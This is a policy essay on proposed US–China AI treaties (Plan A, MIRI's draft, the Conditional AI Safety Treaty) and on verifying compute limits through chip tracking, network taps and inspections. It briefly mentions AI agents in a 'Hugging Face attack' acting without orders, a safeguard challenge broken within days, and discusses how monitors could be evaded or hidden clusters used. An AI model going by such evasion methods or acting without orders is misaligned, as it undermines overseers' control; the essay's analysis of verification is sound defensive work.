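The Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025), drafted by Scholefield and colleagues, would have national AI safety institutes audit large models and give them the power to order a pause. The institutes would set the compute threshold. Their testers would examine each model during training, with access to its inner workings, and would have to be satisfied that it posed no unacceptable risk. The treaty would ideally cover military models and, unlike some other proposals, makes no exception for an international laboratory.

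Like IFP's conditional rule, this sort of promise should be easier for sceptics to accept. But the treaty sets no numerical threshold for "unacceptable", and testers cannot yet measure the risk reliably. They may also have security clearance only for models built in their own country. China would then have to trust an American institute's judgement that an American model was safe, and vice versa.

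As the provisions stand, only work on the model that fails has to stop. The leading country would normally be the first to build a dangerous model, so it would have to wait while the others caught up. That would put its institute under heavy pressure to pass the model. A rule that stopped every country's developers at the same level would at least keep the others from overtaking it.

### Plan A and the MIRI draft

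Two longer proposals would have the United States and China act before any test gives a warning. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, a deal to share a limit on the pace of AI development that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would impose a halt, set out in fifteen articles of treaty text.

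| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| First members | United States and China | United States and China |
| Main prohibitions | Runaway AI research and secret AI research | Large training runs, research towards superintelligence, unmonitored chip clusters |
| Decisions | Each government regulates its own companies | A council in which both founders have a veto |
| Outsiders | Chips only for licensed customers | No AI chips, then sanctions |
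| Punishment | Each side can destroy the other's data centres | Loss of hardware, sanctions and finally force |
| End | When researchers have solved alignment | No fixed date |

Plan A aims to slow AI research, publish it, let others catch up and keep the whole arrangement reversible, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox. Every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain would eventually join. The plan has no single global regulator, but each country could check what the others were doing, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes joint audits. Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff were in constant contact about who would do what, while the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project.

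In the scenario, countries pause in the mid-2030s, when AI can outperform top human experts. The pause may go on indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if countries adopt the plan.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, which would also leave Chinese developers less to build on, and then invite China to match it. The first step would be easier because it needs no negotiation, but the United States would give up some of its lead before China had promised anything.

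The chips that accumulate during a slowdown would let a country that broke the deal race much faster than before. If total AI compute grew 2.5 times a year, it would be about ten times larger after two and a half years and a hundred times larger after five. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains the proposed remedy, "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other side. If China detected a violation, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China's.

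One participant in the online discussion of Plan A would instead restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years. A country would then have much less spare compute to race with if the deal collapsed, although better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit.

MIRI's draft would restrict much more ordinary computing. Besides capping training, it would forbid anyone to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect universities and small companies but hardly any individuals. Nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient AI chips, because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

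The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. The head of its technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The rules would be difficult to relax, as Scher and colleagues intend.

The same veto could stop an inspection. If the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, a surprise visit would need China's consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a 15-seat council approve inspections by majority vote. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept that for its military sites. With the two-member council, each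 would have to rely on its own intelligence services, and would probably treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would attract other countries by offering access to its monitored computers and help with the cost of monitoring. Countries that refused would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and members could ban imports of their AI services. MIRI also worries that a few expert researchers might move to a country outside the agreement, so members would prohibit their people from assisting banned research anywhere and would pay for former AI developers to do safer work.

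Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates its membership in a treaty. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### When should the limits end?

MIRI's draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and experts agree that their methods work. Scher and colleagues also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored development project.

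Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for similar conditions for ending a treaty in older agreements on weapons and the environment and found none. Those agreements mostly deal with a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. States have more reason to agree in advance on what would end an AI treaty, because they would be giving up useful technology while it lasted.

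An ideal condition for ending the limits would measure the real danger, be easy for everyone to check, leave governments some control and have worked before. None of the conditions Finke considers does all of this. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't measure the danger, and companies might spend the final months preparing to race. A few years without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, since the limits themselves might have prevented them. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident on purpose.

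Progress in safety research is closer to what matters, but it is easy to misjudge. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours in total attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none of them got harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people did so within five days.

Finke therefore recommends setting the limits first and the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions. If the members could not agree on its proposal, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider started building one.

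These terms would favour a member that wanted to race, since it could refuse every proposal and wait for the treaty to run out. MIRI's version favours founders that want to keep the limits, because any one of them can veto a change. A member may leave after twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the others may still use force if it then works towards superintelligence. A great power is unlikely to agree to give up so much, but a treaty that members could leave with their chips intact would do little to stop a race.

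### What the United States and China could gain

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that a deal would let both countries take the time they need to make their systems safe, without worrying that the other was cutting corners to get ahead. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit weapons while they were enemies, because both feared an accidental nuclear war. Kokotajlo thinks the case is stronger for AI, since a country's own AI is much more likely to turn on it than its missiles are.

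As a rough illustration, suppose the winner of a race to superintelligence gets 100 and the loser 20, and both governments give the United States an 80% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 84 to the United States (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) and 36 to China. Suppose a deal would give them 140 to share, because neither would end up at the other's mercy. If they split this equally, each gets 70, so China would sign but the United States would rather race.

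Let r be the chance that racing ends in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing and that a deal would have prevented. Racing is then worth 84 × (1 − r) to the United States, which falls below 70 once r is above 17%. An American president who believed r was only 5% would want at least 80 of the 140. That would leave China with 60, still far more than it could expect from racing.

Overconfidence can rule out any deal. If the Americans put their chance of winning at 90% and the Chinese put their own at 40%, they value racing at 92 and 52 respectively. Those values add up to 144, but a deal has only 140 to divide, so it can't satisfy both. A deal becomes possible again if both sides put the chance of catastrophe, r, above 3%.

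These numbers are invented, and real leaders also disagree about r. In 2025 Scher and colleagues accepted that neither government was worried enough to halt AI development.

### Friedman's critique of Plan A

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that states facing a common danger can still disagree about who gets what. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Washington would find these concessions very hard to accept, but Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

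The calculation above suggests that a compromise could exist between these extremes, though keeping to it is the harder problem. The United States might sign because the terms leave it ahead, but Plan A makes companies publish their research, so the lead would shrink every year. Friedman argues that monitoring can detect violations but cannot give a country a reason to keep accepting the rules as the balance of power changes. This seems the most serious objection to Plan A. It is weaker if leaders become very frightened, because a lead is worth little to a country that expects to lose control of its AI.

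Friedman thinks more information might not frighten Chinese leaders. They might understand the danger and still prefer a less capable AI industry under their own control. They see technological self-reliance as essential to the Communist Party's security, and foreign inspectors as a threat to that security.

The plan also relies on each government having the other's strengths. The United States would need something like China's power to direct companies, but private firms own its laboratories and data centres, and Congress, the courts and the states can obstruct the government. China would need to let outsiders audit projects linked to its armed forces. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies are essential to making chips, would want something in return for joining.

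Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as advance notifications, visits to declared civilian data centres and common tests for a few catastrophic abilities, with some relief from export controls in exchange. MIRI's draft takes a similar route, starting with declarations and exchanges of information and adding binding limits later. The disagreement is mostly about whether there is time for gradual steps. They are clearly better if superintelligence is twenty years away, but if it is three years away, they may never lead to binding limits.

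### Elections and changes of leader

A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can leave it just as easily. President Obama agreed limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015, and President Trump abandoned them in 2018. If a president signed Plan A in 2029, it would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036, and China would probably have a new leader before 2040.

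In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) try to make a deal attractive to Trump by presenting it as part of a peacemaker's legacy. This might help persuade him to sign, but it would do less to bind a successor who wanted a different legacy or whose donors included AI companies.

According to Friedman, Plan A's authors give the deal a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 6% a year, and a five-year treaty like Finke's would have a 28% chance of failing in one of these ways. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, rates a breakdown as a bigger risk than a secret project. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at all at 5–20%.

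### Force as the last sanction

MIRI's draft explicitly allows members to use force. If other measures fail, or there is no time for them, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The attacker must publish its reasons and say when it will stop, and it may not annex territory. The other members promise not to treat the attack as aggression.

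The council would review an attack only after it had begun. The council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself. This would make the clause easy to misuse. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and a secret AI project would be even harder to confirm from outside.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A similar attack on China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so a threat to launch one would be much less believable. Force might deter outsiders but would probably not restrain the two countries whose cheating would matter most.

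Plan A's vulnerable data centres are meant to solve this. Destroying computers in Mongolia is less drastic than bombing Texas, so the threat is easier to believe. But Canada and Mongolia have their own interests, as Friedman points out. Also, a country can retaliate with nuclear missiles that survive a first strike, but its data centres abroad would be gone, so each side might want to strike first in a false alarm.

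Forethought questions whether either side could detect violations quickly and reliably enough. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* adds that somebody would have to decide, possibly in very little time, whether missing compute was an accounting error or part of a covert project. A wrong decision would destroy the treaty and much of a country's computing power.

### What happened to earlier treaties

| Treaty | Negotiations began | In force | Time taken |
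|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (nuclear weapons) | 1965 | March 1970 | About 4½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | December 1986 | January 1989 | About 2 years |

Even two years is slow for AI. If the length of the tasks that models can finish doubled every four months, it would grow about 75-fold in that time.

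The Non-Proliferation Treaty has held fairly well because both superpowers wanted it. Countries without nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power, and many already had an ally's protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Four exceptions in more than fifty years is a good record for arms control, but the same record would be a disaster for MIRI's agreement, which is based on the premise that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

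The Chemical Weapons Convention led its members to destroy all their declared stockpiles by 2023. It helped that most armies no longer found the weapons very useful, whereas they see AI as very useful. Syria joined in 2013 and then used chemical weapons again. No member has ever requested one of the convention's surprise inspections, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. This is a bad sign for AI treaties that depend on surprise inspections.

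The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging case. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they could sell substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, and a fund later helped poorer countries comply. When scientists detected new emissions of a banned chemical after 2012, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell again after they published their findings. AI chips also come from very few companies, so trade restrictions could work similarly. But frontier AI developers have no harmless substitute to sell.

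Finke also considers the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships that countries had not yet built. He regards it as relatively successful and would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. However, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the treaty, as its terms allowed, and the limits lapsed two years later. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 in much the same way. Both countries had decided they would be better off without the limits, which is what Friedman expects to happen with AI.

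### US–China talks up to December 2026

American and Chinese scholars began discussing AI and security before their governments did. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. The two governments first held official talks in Geneva in 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted, and the meeting achieved little.

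In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this their first substantive joint statement on AI's national-security risks. He was Biden's national security adviser, so he has an interest in the agreement's reputation. It was still an achievement for two governments that could agree on almost nothing else about AI, but neither had to give up anything it wanted.

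President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. NCAFP (2026), a New York foreign-policy organisation, had predicted that the summit would bring stability but no major deal, partly because officials had prepared too little. Trump had held back new export controls to avoid annoying Xi. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more positive, arguing that the meeting had made discussion of AI more pragmatic. The two countries launched an official AI dialogue that year, and a state visit in September produced a hotline for AI incidents.

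A hotline could be very useful if something like the attack on Hugging Face hit a Chinese company. American officials could explain that the agents had acted without orders, and the two governments could work together to stop them. But a hotline works only if each side believes the other, and it puts no limit on what either country may build. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, two years before they began negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a hotline can be an early step towards a treaty, though it may not lead to one.

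Beijing's own proposals are mostly for common standards and wider access to AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for human control of AI and risk-based testing. It also objected to exclusive groups and supply-chain barriers, which in practice include American export controls. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China wants the United Nations to play a central part, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists the UN's role among the main disagreements with Washington.

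Some Chinese experts want more specific cooperation. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises one who called for incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. The expert did not want security to become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange, but MIRI's agreement would restrict all three. The expert also opposed letting a few technological powers run AI governance as a closed club, and both MIRI's agreement and Plan A begin with only two countries. China would have a lot of power as one of the two, so Beijing might come to accept such a club, but it would have to explain this to the developing countries whose support it has been seeking.

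Advance notice of very large training runs would be a natural next step after the hotline. MIRI lists it among its early measures, and Friedman suggests something close to it. It would give both governments some practice checking each other's statements before either had to rely on them.

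## Verification: how compliance could be checked

Advance notice of a training run is worth little unless the other government can find out whether the notice was true. A full check would have to answer four questions, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. How many AI chips exist?
2. Where are they?
3. What are they computing?
4. What are the people and models in the laboratories working on?

Inspectors also need to look for undeclared data centres, because comparing declared ones with the paperwork won't reveal any that a government has hidden.

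### Counting the chips

Chips are the easiest thing to count because so few companies make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two other reasons to base checks on compute: inspectors can measure it, and few companies have enough of it to matter. Inspectors would record how many chips leave each factory and follow them through sales and customs records to data centres. Any chips neither found at a declared site nor scrapped would need an explanation. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in a similar way. Under Plan A, both countries would send auditors to the factories, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the plan's text.

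Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch's median guess is that journalists and investigators have detected a quarter of all the smuggling.

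Trade records can reveal small leaks, at least in hindsight. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 per shipment, or roughly the price of one AI server.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the best recent test of chip tracking. By November 2025 it had imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 processors. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. Epoch AI estimates that the other 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, because most were newer models.

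US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and carried out an in-person check in Singapore with local police in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, US authorities say in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But Bloomberg's findings, reported in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), show that the company then imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips. In November 2026 the government confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. By then the affair had exposed divisions within the Trump administration, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

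An investigation does not establish guilt, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing processors went to China. As a test of verification, the result is mixed. Comparing imports with a count of the equipment was enough to find a large gap, but explaining it has taken much longer. Nvidia did the counting, although it stood to lose a customer worth billions, and supply continued after Nvidia decided to stop selling. If all the missing processors were in one place, they could perform as much computation in a little over four months as xAI used to train Grok 4.

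A treaty could give inspectors a right of entry and set a deadline for answering their questions. But the suspect might then be a government, which can control its own customs records and police.

### Finding the data centres

An H100 chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A site with 220,000 H100s would use about 300 megawatts, as much as a quarter of a million American homes, though newer chips might need only half that power for the same work. Satellites can look for such a site's buildings, cooling equipment, power lines and heat. They will not find a cluster of 16 H100s, which draws about as much power as three electric cars on home chargers.

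Inspectors can count the chips at a declared site and check their serial numbers. Between visits, a trusted server could estimate a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This works only if the chip is connected and nobody has tampered with it, so inspectors would have to follow up when a chip stopped replying.

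Chips outside data centres pose a different problem, because some are in drones that armies do not want rivals to examine. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

### Could governments find 99% of the chips?

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres that governments could declare, though he calls the figure a bit uncertain. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

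The group's own analysis of secret projects, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is consistent with both figures. It gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.

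Smuggling is a reason to doubt the 99% figure. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the group's range. Many of these chips probably run in ordinary Chinese data centres that Beijing would have to declare, so they would not necessarily be hidden from a treaty. Their share would also fall to about 0.5% after two years if smuggling stopped and the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year. The 99% figure therefore seems achievable if governments tighten chip controls well before a deal, but optimistic for a deal signed now.

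### What could a hidden cluster do?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier examples, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold above which a training run needs approval.

For comparison, a hidden stock of 1% of the world's compute would be about 220,000 H100-equivalents, if 660,000 were 3% of the total at the end of 2025.

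| FLOP | Rule in the draft, or comparison | 16 chips | 220,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring | 18 days | 2 minutes |
| 10²³ | Limit on further training of an existing model | 6 months | 19 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on training | 5 years | 3 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Size of Grok 4's training run | 2,500 years | 66 days |

The 1% figure includes chips waiting for installation. If it included only chips already running, it would be 120,000 to 160,000 chips, and the times in the last column would be up to 1.8 times as long.

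The 16-chip limit looks sensible for a single cluster. Its owner could exceed the approval level within three weeks without anyone noticing, but would need five years to reach the level at which training is banned. The risk is that someone combines many small clusters, since 220,000 chips could be divided into 13,750 clusters of 16. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into training across many sites.

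A hidden 1% of compute is much more dangerous under a halt than under a slowdown. If everyone else stops at 10²⁴ FLOP, a cheat with 220,000 chips passes that limit in an afternoon. Under Plan A, the open projects have about 99 times as much compute and keep improving, so Kokotajlo expects a secret project to fall behind. He adds that anyone who thinks a small secret project could build superintelligence in two years should expect today's giant data centres to do it in months. That is a good argument for a deal over a race, but it doesn't make the deal safe, because a secret project would keep going when Plan A's open projects pause in the mid-2030s. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that the secret project would still need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

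Even a small percentage can be a lot of hardware by the time a deal begins. The group's median estimate of a secret project's hardware, before allowing for the chance of detection, was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The secret project could also copy any algorithm that the open projects published.

### What are the chips doing?

Inspectors who have found the chips still have to check how the owner uses them. The crudest method is to meter electricity, which works because training a model draws power in a different pattern from serving customers. Metering reveals little confidential information, but it cannot show which model is running.

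Inspectors could also limit communication between chips. In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas chips that serve customers mostly send and receive text. Suppose inspectors limit each rack of servers to 10 megabytes a second, enough to carry more than a million words each second. Sending a full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours.

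The actual slowdown could be much smaller, because developers can compress their updates and send them less often. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes are probably ineffective, especially against reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Much of this training consists of running the model, which looks like ordinary use and needs little communication.

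More ambitious designs keep a record of all data entering or leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a tap on every external cable. The tap calculates a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. Later, an auditor picks some traffic at random, the developer has to produce the original data, and a secure facility checks it against the rules. In some versions, a separate computer also repeats the computation to see whether it gets the same result.

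Random sampling makes it practical to audit a data centre's records. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record, however big the data centre is. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the auditor needs to sample about 30,000 for the same chance.

According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, records from taps on a data centre's cables could prove that it runs only approved models, that it hosts no unreported training, and that evaluators tested the real model instead of a decoy. Taps would miss information that leaves the building by other routes, the "side channels" of the title, so engineers would have to block those routes too.

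Some checks could also be built into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that such chips would have to resist physical tampering, possibly by governments, and protect their owners' data. Older chips would lack the built-in checks, though this matters less in a fast-growing industry. If every new chip had them and the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, chips with the checks would make up 60% of the total after one year and 94% after three.

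### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

Repeating a calculation can prove that a program ran as the developer described, but someone still has to decide whether the treaty allows that program. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can decide this for every possible program. The practical solution is to approve specific models and software and forbid everything else by default. This works well for a data centre that serves customers with a handful of models, but badly for research, where every experiment uses new code.

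Safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research. Kokotajlo worries that a company could present work as harmless alignment research when it was making a model more capable, and that a visiting official might not notice. There is no technical test for an experiment's purpose, so experts would have to judge many cases under any rule that treats the two kinds of research differently.

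### Protecting secrets

The two sides also have to agree on who owns the computer that repeats the sampled work. The developer will fear that a computer owned by the inspectors leaks trade secrets, while the inspectors will fear that one owned by the developer produces false results.

If engineers could limit leaks from the inspectors' computer to 1,000 bits a second, a thief would need about 250 years to extract a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. A ten-page description of a new training method is only about 240,000 bits and would leak in four minutes. Such a limit can therefore protect a model's weights quite well, but not the training method that made the model good or customers' conversations, which are also small enough to leak.

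MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes examining the samples on computers with no outside connection. Its fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets developers prove a calculation correct without revealing the data. In one experiment on tiny models, a proof took more than a million times as long as the calculation. At that speed, developers could prove only a very small sample, though that may be enough.

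### The people and the models

Evaluators embedded in a company can learn things that monitoring its network cables would not reveal, as METR's staff did through interviews at Anthropic. An embedded evaluator can ask why a team has moved to a new project, or notice that engineers have stopped reading a model's work before using it.

Continuing access also makes it harder to time a violation between inspections. Kokotajlo points out that if auditors visit once a month, a company has a month to do what it likes after they leave. This is one reason he wants laboratories to publish their research logs as they go.

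Evaluators can check only a small part of what they are allowed to see. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were studying a single incident and still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. They were also there by invitation. The White House accord requires companies to hire auditors by 31 December, but the companies choose the auditors themselves, and a treaty could hardly rely on that arrangement.

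American evaluators would also have to work in Chinese laboratories, and Chinese evaluators in American ones. IFP describes a way to limit what they learn. A trusted AI system would inspect the confidential material, report only whether it had found a violation, and then have its memory wiped. Each government would first have to be sure that the other had not given the system secret instructions, and nobody yet knows how to rule that out.

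Interviews and whistleblowers are less technical and may be harder to fool. If each of 500 staff on a secret project had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of telling an outsider, the probability that someone talked would be 39% in the first year and 78% over three years. A government could lower these odds by choosing loyal staff and isolating them, and replacing most of them with AI systems would lower the odds further. Whistleblowers also need somewhere safe to go. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, and IFP wants Congress to legislate as well, but someone who exposed a secret Chinese military project would face much greater risks than losing a job.

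Intelligence agencies can check compliance without the other side's permission. IFP wants American agencies to track foreign compute through satellite images, intercepted communications, informants and chip sales. It expects them to do much of the checking if governments make a deal before better verification technology is ready. But an agency often cannot publish its evidence without exposing its source, so other countries may not believe its claims.

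### Research that needs little compute

No method of counting or monitoring chips would detect theoretical work done on a whiteboard. A participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan named researchers whose work on AI theory needs almost no compute, and expected this to remain true for decades. Inspectors could interview such researchers but could not measure their thinking.

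Better algorithms would eventually make small clusters dangerous as well. A cluster of 16 H100s can do 10²³ FLOP in six months, which is 1/5,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, such a cluster could train a model as capable as Grok 4 by early 2029. If it falls threefold a year, the cluster could do so by 2033. Both dates assume that research continues at its present rate.

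Being able to train a model like Grok 4 on university-sized hardware wouldn't be a disaster in itself, because Grok 4 is not superintelligence. But Astral Codex Ten accepts that once such hardware can train a dangerous AI, a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible, since anyone could hide a few scattered machines. Compute verification can gain time, but how much depends on the rate of progress, which nobody measures well.

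### How much would it cost, and when could it be ready?

The AI Futures Project expects the first verification equipment to cost a few billion dollars in total and to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. For a $10 billion data centre, that is $10 million to $100 million.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by Cankaya, gives a similar estimate for network taps alone. Taps on external traffic would cost less than 0.01% of a data centre's price, and taps on traffic between its machines would cost 0.2–1.5%. The group's figure therefore looks about right for equipment, if slightly low at the top end. Running costs could be higher. A checker can repeat a calculation exactly only if the original software avoids small random differences, and Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that avoiding them reduces speed by about 5%. DeepSeek reports very little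 slowdown.

Astral Codex Ten's estimate that the technology would take one to two years to develop is much less convincing. According to Friedman, the group's own verification assessment concedes that core work on physical inspection, side channels, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification. In one early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, erasing a server rack's memory in a way that outsiders could verify took about a day and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. One to two years might be possible with a lot more money and people, but it is still too uncertain to plan a treaty around.

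| Method | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | In use, but slow and incomplete |
| Satellites and other intelligence | In use by governments |
| Counting chips on site | Some checks by Nvidia and officials; no treaty right |
| Embedded evaluators | At Anthropic and OpenAI, with the companies' consent |
| Security features in chips | On sale, but not built to resist a hostile government |
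| Communication limits, replay and memory wipes | Designs and early tests |
| Network taps for treaty checks | Designs; Cankaya calls for pilots |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for AI | Experiments on small models |
| AI inspectors and a fully verifiable data centre | Proposals |

IFP argues that a government can probably enforce rules on its own companies today, because it can take them to court. An international deal made now would need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns, and IFP fears that "pacing" would then turn into a pause. Better verification tools would let countries forbid the most dangerous work and allow the rest.

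### A consortium to build the tools

As a remedy, IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by the industry and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. It would decide what governments need to verify, pay engineering teams, and provide hardware to test on. A rack-scale system can cost over $3 million, and IFP thinks a good test cluster might cost tens of millions.

The most useful part of the plan may be a contest in which teams from companies and national AI institutes would each get a small cluster, agree to mock treaties, and try to break them without getting caught. Prizes would go to teams that cheated successfully and to teams that proved another had cheated. The consortium would then build a full data centre and have intelligence agencies look for ways to deceive its monitors. IFP would also like the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to run its own programme.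 DARPA's predecessor developed ways to detect Soviet explosions for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

AI companies and chipmakers would help design the devices that would later monitor them. They know the hardware best, but they would have an interest in weak or cheap monitors, and the biggest could favour designs that suit their own data centres. Letting outside teams attack the equipment, and publishing what they find, would partly guard against this.

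Governments can start without waiting for the consortium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to fill its gaps quickly once leaders want a deal. The United States and China could each start by letting the other count the chips in one civilian data centre. This would require no new technology.

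## International bodies: panels, inspectorates and joint projects

Two governments can count each other's chips without a new organisation, but when dozens are involved, somebody has to write common rules, employ the inspectors and decide who has broken the agreement. Proposals for an international AI body differ mostly in how much power it would have. The weakest would only assess evidence. A stronger one would set standards and certify the national regulators that enforce them, or send its own inspectors into data centres. The most powerful would build frontier AI itself.

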